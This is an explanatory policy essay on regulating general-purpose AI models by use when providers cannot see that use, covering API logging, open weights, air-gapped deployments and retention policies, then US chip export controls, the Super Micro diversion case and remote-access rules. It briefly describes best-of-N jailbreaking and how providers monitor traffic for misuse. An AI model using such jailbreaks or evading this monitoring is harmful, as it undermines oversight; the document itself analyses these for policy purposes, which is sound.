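# Regulating general-purpose AI models by their use when the provider cannot see that use

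## Why the provider often cannot see how its model is used

A general-purpose AI model can perform many different tasks, such as drafting a letter, checking a contract, writing software or answering a question about a medicine. Other companies can also build it into many different products. The company that develops the model and makes it available is its provider. Lawmakers who want to prevent harmful uses tend to look to the provider first, because it made the model and usually has the money and staff to act. But the provider often does not know what people are doing with the model. Sellers of other products have had the same problem. Exporters have shipped chips to buyers who hid the final user, and doctors use medical devices off-label, meaning for purposes the device's authorisation does not cover.

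One example is the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which OpenAI discusses in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). Vulnerabilities are flaws that an intruder could exploit, and the code's owner might send the request in order to repair them. An attacker who has obtained the code can send the same words, and a model that answers will return much the same list. OpenAI concedes that restrictions meant to stop attackers have also hindered people working in good faith.

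### From provider to user

Up to four parties stand between a model and its effects. The provider trains the model. A cloud host, such as Amazon or Microsoft, may run it on its own computers and sell access. A downstream developer adapts the model or builds a product on it, such as a customer-service chatbot for banks. The user types the request and acts on the answer. Sometimes fewer parties are involved. For example, a person who opens ChatGPT deals directly with OpenAI.

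A provider that runs its own model usually sells access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to the provider's servers. Every prompt and answer then passes through the provider's machines. Küspert, Moës and Dunlop (2023) point out in *The value chain of general-purpose AI* that this lets the provider keep logs, look for patterns of misuse and cut off access. A cloud host that runs the model is in a similar position, and it also knows who pays the bill.

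The downstream developer knows what its product is for and often who its customers are, but it may know little about the underlying model. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, warn that such companies may lack the access or information to spot the risks their own modifications create, while the original developer is unlikely to predict every modification. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, attribute this to the technology, because a company can fine-tune an existing model (train it further on its own data) without knowing how the provider built it, and the provider need not know that the fine-tuning will happen or why. The user knows the purpose best but sees only their own exchange.

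So the provider knows most about the model, while the companies that build products on it know most about its purpose. The number of products makes it hard to bring this knowledge together. In early 2023, when the industry was far smaller, Küspert and colleagues cited a count of more than 600 apps built on GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, with over 100 intended purposes between them.

### Four ways the provider loses sight

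The provider sees least when it publishes the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produced. Anyone can then download this open-weight model and run it on their own machines. Küspert and colleagues describe the download as the only interaction between the provider and the downstream developer, after which the provider loses control over what follows. Users need their own computing power or a host to rent it from, but renting does not necessarily let the provider see how the model is used. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lets customers run other companies' models on its Bedrock service. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, it stores traffic to OpenAI's models for up to 30 days if automated filters flag it, but exempts four open-weight models from that rule. AWS shares none of the stored material with the provider.

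A provider that keeps its weights secret can also lose sight of the model if a customer runs it on its own network. This was partly at issue in the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic's usage policies forbid autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and in April 2026 Anthropic responded in a filing to a federal appeals court that it cannot manipulate Claude once the model is running on classified military networks, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* (2026). The company also told the court that it has no visibility into the deployed model and no "kill switch", as Axios reported in *Anthropic* (2026). If that is right, Anthropic had no technical means of detecting either of the banned uses on those networks.

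The filing is a litigant's account, and Anthropic had reason to play down its control, because the Pentagon's complaint, as summarised by Axios, was that the company was meddling in how the military could use its technology in sensitive operations. An earlier episode is at least consistent with the filing. After reports that the military had used Claude in the raid to capture Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, an official told Axios that Anthropic had asked whether the reports were true (*Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud*, 2026). Anthropic denied having discussed any specific operations, and neither account has the company learning of the use from its own records.

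Similar arrangements exist outside the Pentagon. Sambi (2026), a vice president at Google, announced new ways to run the company's Gemini models in a customer's own data centre. One of the two versions of Google's platform for this is "air-gapped", meaning fully disconnected from outside networks. DataCentreNews UK reports that Google says it cannot shut that version down remotely.

Contract terms can also limit what a provider sees, though less severely. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API traffic for up to 30 days to look for abuse, and these may include prompts and responses. Customers that OpenAI approves can have their content left out of the logs, most fully under Zero Data Retention. Automated systems still check each request as it passes through, but OpenAI cannot review the excluded content later, except for images that may show child sexual abuse, which it still keeps.

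Providers need to look back at past requests because some misuse shows only across many of them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through. Espionage and extortion campaigns may be just as hard to recognise from a single message. For this reason, Anthropic has required 30 days' retention for its most capable models since June 2026, including for business customers that previously had no retention. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, mainly when an automated system has raised a flag.

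Many customers in regulated industries found these terms hard to accept, and Anthropic has made concessions. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes an Anthropic scheme that stores the monitoring data in the customer's cloud account. Automated systems search a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse and send what they find to the customer, without requiring review by Anthropic staff. That should work well for a bank looking for a stolen password or a rogue employee, but it looks weaker when the customer itself is misusing the model. OpenAI previewed its own version in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). This version sends OpenAI an alert containing only the category and severity of the suspected activity, and OpenAI's staff see the content only if the customer chooses to share it.

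Providers also lose sight of use when customers reach a model through another company, which then does the monitoring. Microsoft states that when a business uses OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, OpenAI cannot see the prompts or the answers. Microsoft monitors that use itself, but it also lets approved customers switch off storage and human review. For Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, Anthropic requires that human review be possible, so Amazon's customers must agree to let Amazon keep their prompts for up to 30 days, during which Amazon may read them. Anthropic receives none of this data, according to AWS's *Data retention*, so it cannot check what any reviewer saw.

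Downstream developers can also make use harder to see, because a chatbot with a million users may look like one account to the provider or the host. OpenAI deals with this by contractually requiring customers with reduced logging to make sure that their own users follow OpenAI's policies. Anthropic's *Covered Models* allows certain products built on Claude to offer zero retention to their own business customers. The name on an account can also mislead, as in the cases of misuse Anthropic reports that involved credentials stolen from enterprise customers.

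Finally, even a provider that can read everything may not know what the text is for. In an OpenAI example, a user asks GPT-5.5 for a working exploit of a publicly documented flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. By default, the system flags the chat as a possible security risk, or the model declines and offers something defensive instead, such as a tool that checks which version is installed. Both a team testing its own repairs and an intruder could use the exploit, and the provider cannot confirm from the conversation alone whether the owner of the target system has given permission.

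Reading more of a customer's text helps a provider only up to a point. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, an OpenAI representative told reporters that requests that each look like ordinary research may together reveal an attempted attack. But a hired security tester also leaves a long record of probing a network. Anthropic accepts that automated flags include false positives and that a person still adds something by clearing them. When Amazon's systems detect a possible violation, AWS may ask the customer for information about how it is using the service, and may suspend the customer if it does not reply.

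### What can trigger a legal duty

A law that places duties on any of these parties must say what triggers them. A capability-based duty depends on what a product can do, or on a proxy for that, such as the amount of computation used in training. Wang and colleagues are sceptical of such proxies, but explain that lawmakers use them because the many applications of a general-purpose model have little in common except technical properties like size and computing use, which are easy to measure.

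A use-based obligation starts from the purpose a product's maker intends or the purpose someone uses it for. European Union product law largely works this way and assumes that every product has an "intended purpose". While the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, Küspert and colleagues observed that general-purpose models fit this approach badly because their purposes are by definition underdetermined.

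A user-based obligation depends on who receives or uses the product. Export controls that forbid sales to named companies are one example. OpenAI voluntarily applies the same idea in its Trusted Access programme, which gives people access to more permissive security tools based on their identity and how much OpenAI trusts them.

One set of rules can depend on a model's capability, who uses it, and what they do with it. Anthropic's terms for its strongest models are a private-sector example. Anthropic lists a model when it crosses a capability threshold, and listed models are subject to 30-day retention. Some eligible customers get a temporary exemption based on who they are. The usage policy covers everyone and is based on what they do.

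### Four questions for every regime

Export control, medical-device law and AI regulation use different vocabularies, and a comparison needs some common questions:

1. What triggers the duty: a capability, a use or a user?
2. Who bears it? The candidates are the provider, the host, the downstream developer and the user, or their counterparts in other trades.
3. What must that party know in order to comply, and can it find out?
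4. What happens when it is wrong?

The four kinds of blindness matter most for the third question. A provider can do little to fulfil a duty to prevent a certain use if its model runs on a disconnected network, though the customer who runs it there could comply. A provider can fulfil a duty to test the model before release with what it can learn in its own laboratory, but the tests will not reveal who will later use the model.

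When someone asks a model to list the flaws in a piece of software, the provider can make two errors. It can let an attacker get the list and break in, or it can refuse the code's owner, so that the flaws stay open. Either error can leave the software exposed, so refusing is not automatically the safe choice. With the same information, a stricter filter will generally reduce the first error and increase the second. Better information can reduce both, but someone has to collect it, and customers who want zero retention object to that. Microsoft warns customers who opt out of human review that its abuse detection may become less accurate. An abusive customer may then go unnoticed, or an innocent one may lose access because no person looked at the flag.

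## Chips sold to a false end user

A company that exports AI chips is in roughly the same position as a provider that publishes its model's weights. It knows what the product can do, but after delivery it may not know where the product is or who is running it. US export law bases its controls on capability, use and user at once, and sets out in some detail how much a seller has to find out about a customer.

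### Items, uses and users

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover dual-use items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. BIS publishes a list that describes controlled items by their technical characteristics. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends mainly on the item's entry in that list and the destination country.

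The entry for AI chips, 3A090, is based on a measure called "total processing performance". BIS calculates it by multiplying the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, by the bit length of those operations, which is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each value. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit values, so its total processing performance is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. In October 2023 BIS set the main threshold at 4,800, with a lower one of 1,600 for chips with enough performance per square millimetre. An exporter can calculate a chip's total processing performance from its data sheet without knowing anything about the buyer.

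Exporters may still sell chips above the threshold if BIS grants a licence, and its licensing policy changes over time. According to The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war*, the White House announced in December 2025 that it would allow sales of certain chips to approved customers in China, and in January 2026 BIS replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for some older hardware.

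Part 744 of the regulations adds requirements that depend on how an item will be used and who will use it. An exporter needs a licence to ship even an ordinary pump to any country if the exporter knows that the buyer will use it to make chemical weapons. Similar rules cover nuclear explosives, missiles and military intelligence. Part 744 also contains lists of named users, and BIS can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter.

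A seller can apply the performance threshold with a data sheet and an address, but needs knowledge of the customer to apply the rules on end use. How those rules apply therefore depends heavily on what "knowledge" means.

### What the seller has to know

Under the regulations, an exporter has knowledge of a circumstance if it knows that the circumstance exists or is substantially certain to occur, or if it is aware of a high probability of either. Officials can infer that awareness from evidence that the exporter consciously disregarded facts it had or wilfully avoided learning others. So if the facts a server maker had made it very likely that its servers were going to China, it cannot defend itself by showing that nobody told it.

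BIS explains how to apply this standard in its "Know Your Customer" guidance, a supplement to Part 732 of the regulations. The exporter first looks for red flags, which are abnormal circumstances suggesting that an item may be headed for an improper use, user or destination. Examples include a customer who will not say what the product is for, turns down routine installation or gives a freight company as the final address. Another is an order for equipment set to the wrong mains voltage for the stated destination, since the buyer may plan to run it elsewhere.

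A mismatch between the product and the buyer's business is also a warning sign. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes a case in Tampa, Florida, in which prosecutors allege that Janford Realtor acted as the buyer of Nvidia processors bound for China. Prosecutors said Janford had never completed a property deal. A seller that checked this customer would have had good reason to ask why an estate agent needed AI chips.

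If there are no red flags, the exporter can generally rely on what the customer says, and BIS does not expect it to verify this unless a specific rule requires it. Once a red flag appears, the exporter must ask about the end use, the end user and the final country, then review the whole transaction again. If the answers explain the red flag, the sale can go ahead. If they do not, the exporter should drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS and wait. An exporter that ships anyway risks BIS finding that it had knowledge.

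A company might try to escape these rules by learning as little as possible. BIS calls this self-blinding and forbids it. For example, managers may not tell sales staff to discourage customers from discussing how they plan to use the product. BIS usually treats a policy of avoiding bad news as an aggravating factor when it punishes a violation.

BIS also warns that an employee's knowledge can count as the company's knowledge, so it advises firms to get information about doubtful sales to senior people who can evaluate it. This is sensible if the sales staff are careless, but it depends on the senior people wanting the rules to work.

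The knowledge standard also limits a seller's responsibility further down the supply chain. Some customers buy chips directly from Nvidia, but many buy from server builders or from the many resellers around the world. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what happens after a resale unless they have knowledge that the reseller intends to divert the chips. The reseller is liable even if it is foreign, because US export law applies to the goods wherever they go. However, US officials may need a foreign government's help to see the reseller's records.

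### Listed companies and their subsidiaries

A seller can avoid some of this investigation by searching for the customer's name on the Entity List. The list, in Part 744, names companies, institutes and people that US officials have reasonable cause to believe are, or may become, involved in activities contrary to national security or foreign policy. An exporter needs a licence to send them the items specified in their entries, which can include everything the regulations cover.

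The Entity List can only contain names that officials already suspect. On 23 November 2026 BIS added seven companies from Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, amid concern that advanced chips were reaching unauthorised users through Southeast Asia. Three of them have "Megaspeed" in their names, according to a news report by 日本時事新聞, *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに 東南アジア経由の先端半導体の転用を警戒* (2026). Exporters who checked the list before that date would not have found these companies, and they will not find a new company set up under a new name either.

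A listed company can also buy through a subsidiary. For most of the list's history, a legally separate subsidiary did not inherit its parent's restrictions, although a listed parent was a reason for the seller to be careful. In September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extends the restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed companies. The rule adds stakes together, so it covers a buyer that is 30 percent owned by one listed company and 25 percent owned by another. An exporter that knows a buyer has a listed owner must find out how large the stake is. If it cannot, it must resolve the doubt some other way or apply for a licence.

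The rule was in force for about six weeks before BIS suspended it from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026. On the day the suspension was due to end, BIS extended it until 10 January 2027 in its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). The notice gives no policy reason, but DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) connects the extension to the trade truce between the United States and China. While the suspension lasts, an exporter may sell to an unlisted subsidiary of a listed company without a licence if no other control applies.

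The Affiliates Rule would help against a listed company that buys through its own subsidiaries. It would help much less against an independent company that agrees to pose as the customer, as prosecutors say one did in the Super Micro case.

### The Super Micro case

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three men connected with Super Micro Computer, a California company that builds servers with Nvidia chips. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president for business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was general manager of the Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor whom prosecutors call a broker and "fixer". The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* details the charges. These are allegations, and only Sun has since pleaded guilty.

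Prosecutors say that Liaw and Chang directed executives at a Southeast Asian company ("Company-1" in the indictment) to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, and from there they went to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The servers contained chips such as the H100, H200 and B200, which needed a licence for export to China, and neither the defendants nor Super Micro had one.

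Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025. The Justice Department says that servers worth at least $510 million, about a fifth of that total, were diverted to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. It does not say that all of the servers went there.

Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits as Company-1's orders grew, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which examines the indictment. Prosecutors say that Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases, which made it look as though Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

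The auditors still expected to see servers, so the defendants allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas while the real machines were already in China. EconoTimes reports that Super Micro's compliance team counted 2,107 servers at its audit in August 2025. If those were replicas, as prosecutors allege, the audit gave false assurance. According to The Next Web's account of the indictment, an auditor who should have been on site for a separate inspection was being entertained elsewhere at Company-1's expense.

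In December 2025 the Commerce Department made its own post-shipment verification visit, to check that exported goods were where the exporter said they would be. Prosecutors say that Sun and another broker prepared some of the same dummies beforehand, using a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and move them. A surveillance camera filmed them doing it. During the visit, one defendant allegedly posed as a law firm assistant.

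The Justice Department described "an attempt to pass" the government inspection but did not say what the officer concluded. The dummies may have fooled the officer, or the government may already have suspected Company-1. Prosecutors obtained the indictment about three months later, so even a pass would not have protected the defendants for long.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court. Sun's plea is very strong evidence that a diversion scheme existed, but it does not establish that Liaw or Chang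 took part, which prosecutors must prove separately.

Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro itself. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, said the men had deceived the company. In August 2026 the company said its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme, but that statement does not cover Liaw, who had resigned from the board in March.

### When the seller's own staff are involved

There were red flags in this case, if the indictment is accurate. The compliance team saw that a customer was buying more servers than it seemed able to house, so it held shipments and asked questions, much as BIS's guidance requires. But the answers came from people who wanted the sales to go through. Checking a customer's lease is little help in finding out whether it has a data centre if a colleague helped to forge the lease.

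The guidance treats the company as a single party that either looks into a doubtful sale or avoids doing so, but a company has a sales side, which earns money when the order ships, and a compliance side, which can usually only delay it. Liaw ran business development and sat on the board, so he outranked the people asking the questions. Prosecutors say the defendants acted to increase sales and revenue. A compliance officer in that position may have to choose between accepting a plausible document and accusing one of the company's founders.

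It is therefore hard to say whether Super Micro "knew." BIS can attribute an employee's knowledge to the company, and prosecutors say a senior vice president knew everything. But they also say the defendants deceived the compliance team, so the company seems to have been partly a victim. There are still good reasons to hold it responsible. If a firm could escape liability whenever the guilty employee had hidden the facts from colleagues, it would have little reason to give its compliance staff real power. But liability that ignores honest effort might discourage firms from looking for problems.

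Super Micro's shares fell 33 percent in a day after the indictment became public, according to Fortune (2026), which also noted that this was not the company's first encounter with this type of export violation. Its independent directors began investigating both the alleged conduct and the company's trade compliance programme. The loss gives shareholders a strong reason to want better controls, but it came when the servers were already gone.

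Some observers conclude that the government relies too heavily on sellers. FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026) makes that argument in its title. The Next Web makes the broader criticism that officials enforce the controls mainly at the point of sale and rely almost entirely on the buyer's declared use and each intermediary's honesty. That criticism understates the checking done at Super Micro, where both the company and the government sent people to look at the goods after delivery, although seeing boxes with the right stickers on them proved very little.

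### How well different checks work

Avellar and Grunewald rate ten methods of checking on exported chips that the government or companies could introduce within about a year. They consider three kinds of opponent: a well-funded organisation linked to a state, a business buying through shell companies, and a broker set up to supply forbidden customers. A "high" rating means all three would find it difficult to evade the method. "Medium" means a sophisticated opponent could get round it, and "low" means a moderately resourced opponent could defeat it alone. Avellar and Grunewald based the ratings on their own judgement, not on trials.

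| Method | What the checker does | Effectiveness | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Traces a sample of chips through invoices, shipping papers and warehouse records | Low | Not invasive |
| On-site inspection | Visits and compares the chips with the records | High | Invasive |
| Remote video inspection | Watches the data centre through fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
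| Directed video walkthrough | Tells staff carrying a camera where to go and what to open | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Random return requests | Asks the owner to send in particular chips at short notice | High | Relatively invasive |
| Delay-based location | Times a chip's replies to servers in known places | High | Not invasive |
| Enhanced customer checks | Looks into the buyer's owners, executives and links to listed companies | Medium | Not invasive |
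| Audits of customer checks | Reviews whether the seller really did its checks | Medium | Not invasive |
| Declared use against line of business | Compares the stated purpose with company records | Low | Not invasive |
| Audits of computing supplied | Adds up what a cloud company provides to each customer | Medium | Relatively invasive |

The low rating for checks of declared use matters most for the comparison with AI models, because a use-based rule depends on knowing what the customer will do with the product. A seller can ask what the chips are for and compare the answer with business registries and annual reports. This might expose a small biology laboratory that orders far more computing power than its work needs. But a serious opponent can set up or buy a company whose business would justify the order. Avellar and Grunewald recommend the method mainly for customers in places with a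 low risk of diversion, or as one check among several.

They add that some of the most worrying uses, such as developing weapons of mass destruction, may not need exceptionally large amounts of computing power, so a seller looking for oversized orders could miss them. Capability thresholds have a similar problem, since a rule that covers only the most powerful chips doesn't address harmful work that weaker chips can do.

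All three methods with a high rating establish where a chip is. Location is easier to check than purpose, because a chip can only be in one place and its owner can be told to show it. But location is only a partial substitute for purpose, since a chip in an approved data centre in Malaysia could still be doing forbidden work for someone elsewhere who has remote access to it.

The Super Micro case may cast doubt on the high rating for on-site inspection. Drawing on that case, Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors receive the names and credentials of the company's representatives in advance and check them on arrival, examine labels for tampering, and test whether the equipment works. Better still, inspectors could switch on a sample of chips and verify their identity using the cryptographic keys built into them, a test that a replica with a genuine sticker would fail. The rating is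 reasonable for inspections done this way, but generous for one that only counts boxes.

Randomly requesting the return of chips would avoid the problem of staged warehouses. BIS would keep a register of serial numbers, pick some at random and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a US embassy or similar office. If an owner with a large stock has secretly sold a fraction *f* of its chips and BIS requests *n* chips, the probability that at least one is missing is about 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. With a fifth of the chips gone, 20 requests would find a missing chip about 99 percent of the time. With a twentieth gone, the figure falls to about 64 percent. The method therefore suits large diversions like the alleged Super Micro scheme better than small leaks. It would also need trained staff, secure storage and the register, which does not yet exist.

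Delay-based location checks how far a chip could be from a trusted server by timing the chip's reply to a message. Signals travel through optical fibre at roughly 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 500 kilometres away. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million to develop and the servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year to run. Nvidia is developing a version, and a bill that would require location checks on exported chips passed a House committee unanimously in March 2026. An opponent might still defeat the check by taking over a timing server or exploiting faster network routes.

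The method works only once somebody has installed the chips and connected them to a network. Company-1 was supposedly keeping its servers in storage, where they could not have responded. But AI servers lose value quickly, so a customer ought to attract attention if hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of them do not respond for months.

Enhanced customer checks get a medium rating. The seller, or an outside auditor, would collect the names of the buyer's owners and executives and check them against databases of company records. This can uncover a hidden link to a listed company before anything ships, but it cannot show what the buyer does afterwards, so a company with no such link may pass even if it has agreed to resell the chips. Auditing these checks would give some protection against sellers that do them only superficially, though whoever chooses and pays the auditor would also need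 oversight. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could accredit auditors, which it currently has no system for doing.

### Do imperfect checks help?

Avellar and Grunewald argue that a check can be worth having even if a determined smuggler can get round it, as long as doing so is expensive or risky, and that several checks together should cost more to evade than one. They accept that most of their methods depend to some degree on material from the exporter or the owner, either of whom could falsify it.

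The Super Micro case gives this argument some support. The alleged scheme needed thousands of replicas, rented warehouses, forged leases, a cooperative auditor and people willing to lie to a federal officer. Each of these added to the expense and to the number of people who might talk. Prosecutors have also published stills from a video recording of the preparations. According to EconoTimes, Sun's plea agreement requires him to give information and testimony if prosecutors want it. Without inspections, there would have been no need for the replicas, and the government would have had less evidence of an intent to deceive.

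But the cost of the deception has to be large compared with the profit from the sales, and the public accounts give neither figure. A warehouse full of imitation servers probably cost no more than a small fraction of $2.5 billion. The checks apparently did not stop $510 million worth of equipment from leaving in a few weeks. They seem to have done more to help prosecutors afterwards than to keep the chips out of China.

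More checks help only if they can fail separately. Suppose three checks each miss half of all diversions. If their failures are unrelated, a diversion gets past all three one time in eight. If all three rely on documents and access arranged by the same corrupt manager, it may get past them nearly half the time. Two customer checks and an audit, all run through the seller's own staff, could therefore be much less useful than one message sent directly to a working chip.

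BIS has since taken over part of the decision from the seller. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the buyer is headquartered in the US. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS cited the risk of diversion. In one of the other smuggling cases, prosecutors said that shipments labelled for Malaysia or Singapore had not needed a licence at the time. Now the exporter must apply before such a sale, so an official can ask who the buyer is.

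The official will mostly read papers from the exporter and the buyer, and a forged lease can fool the government as well as a compliance team. BIS has some advantages, since it can compare applications from competing sellers and earns nothing from the sale, but its staff and technology are limited. Honest buyers in five countries will have to wait while it decides, and smugglers may move to a sixth country.

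## Customer checks by data centres that rent out chips

A Chinese company that cannot get a licence for Nvidia's best chips can try to rent them instead. For example, it can sign a contract with a data centre in Malaysia, then send its software and data and receive the results over the internet. The chips never move, so checking their location would not reveal the rental. Until November 2026 such rentals were generally lawful, because US export law did not treat renting out a computer as an export.

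According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), the Singapore company Megaspeed supplies Chinese companies with computing power from chips in Southeast Asian data centres. US officials also suspect it of diverting chips into China, which would have been illegal all along.

### Why renting was not an export

In January 2009, BIS (2009) answered a request about grid and cloud computing, in which customers store data or run programs on someone else's machines. It concluded that providing computing capacity is a service and not in itself an export. DeButts (2014) notes that this applies only if the provider does not export controlled software or technology in the process.

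BIS issued a second opinion in January 2011, on "deemed exports", which occur when someone releases controlled technology to a foreign national, even inside the United States. Nixon Peabody (2011), a law firm, pointed out that the opinions covered few situations and made cloud users, not providers, responsible for compliance. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) likewise concluded from the 2009 opinion that only the customer could be the exporter and therefore liable.

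The third opinion, BIS (2014), concerned online shops whose customers use software in the cloud without downloading it. BIS kept to its earlier position. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), it saw no export as long as the foreign user could not download the software and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

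This division of duties makes sense for a customer who stores controlled blueprints on a foreign server, since the customer knows what is in the files. It works badly for AI training. A Chinese company that trained a model on rented chips, using its own data and software, might not have exported anything controlled. In that case the company had no duty, and the provider had none either because it was selling a service.

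There was an exception for the worst uses. According to Avellar and Grunewald, BIS warned in May 2025 that Americans who provide services for training AI models may need a licence if they know that the work will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence for companies based in arms-embargoed countries. But a company that rents out chips by the hour seldom knows that much about its customers' work.

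### Proposals to make providers check

In 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government require companies that rent out computing power to run know-your-customer schemes for advanced AI development. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compares this to anti-money-laundering rules, which make banks check their customers because the money has to pass through them. Heim and colleagues later suggested that computing providers could also keep records, verify claims and enforce rules.

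Customer checks suit the training of large models, which uses many chips for weeks or months, so a data centre deals with a few big customers it can identify. Ansari points out that the checks are harder to apply to the running of finished models, where the data centre may receive huge numbers of small requests, many generated by software. The US has not adopted the scheme as a whole, though parts of it have appeared in later measures.

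In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required US cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal relied on emergency powers, so the department did not need to argue that renting was an export. The rule would not have covered a Malaysian company that rented out its own chips. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting duty. The identity checks were based on an older order, but the department does not appear to have issued a final rule on them either.

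Congress has considered a more direct solution, the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access itself where it threatens national security or foreign policy. Representative Michael Lawler, who introduced the bill in 2025, told the House that the existing "physical export controls" did not apply to such access and that this gave China "a real tool to sidestep" them. The House has passed the bill, and Senator McCormick has introduced a version in the Senate. Unless the Senate passes the bill before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next one.

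Meanwhile BIS focused on the companies that buy chips. Its guidance of May 2025 told exporters to treat it as a red flag if a cloud company could not affirm that its users were not headquartered in China. In January 2026 BIS went further for the chips it had begun to consider licensing for China. The licence terms require the final recipient to run "rigorous" customer checks that keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely (Federal Register, 2026). These terms do not bind buyers whose chips needed no licence.

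### What the November 2026 rule requires

The interim rule in force since 19 November 2026 makes such checks necessary in many more cases. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that one fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen such an arrangement before.

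The rule still does not classify renting as an export, but regulates the chips instead. Under the new section 744.24, anyone who exports advanced AI chips, or passes them on abroad, needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to certain companies. These are companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or Cuba. "Knowledge" has the same broad meaning as elsewhere in the regulations. BIS will decide licence applications case by case.

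A customer's ultimate parent is the company at the top of its chain of ownership. A Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company therefore counts as Chinese, while the Beijing office of a French company does not. Where the customer's engineers work makes no difference.

A data centre can also come under the rule long after it bought its chips. Suppose a Malaysian operator acquired 2,000 H100s to serve local banks and now wants to lease them to a company in Shenzhen. The chips would not cross a border, but the export regulations count a change of end use or end user within a foreign country as a "transfer", which can require a licence. Morrison Foerster note that this holds even if the operator had no part in the original export. Building the chips into a foreign-made machine does not exempt the operator either, because the usual allowance for small amounts of American content does not apply.

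Data centres that already provided this much computing power to such customers have 90 days from the effective date, or until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they carry on without one, they "face future export restrictions", according to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). That sounds more like a threat to block future chip deliveries than to fine operators for past ones. It should work on operators that plan to expand, but less well on those that already have all the chips they want. Morrison Foerster also consider some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier deployments open to challenge, so operators may disagree with BIS about whether their existing business was lawful.

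Because the rule depends on an export or a transfer abroad, it appears to leave out data centres in the United States. A chip that goes from a warehouse in California to a data centre in Virginia never leaves the country, and the 2009 opinion would still cover a Chinese company that rents it. Wiley thinks the rule narrows BIS's old position without entirely overturning it. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clearer authority over rentals that the rule leaves out.

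### How many chips reach the threshold

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, the same measure that BIS uses to decide which chips it controls. The operator adds up the chips' scores on this measure. Nvidia's published speeds for 16-bit arithmetic give these results:

| Chip | Trillions of operations per second | Score per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
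|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H100 or H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 759 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 334 |

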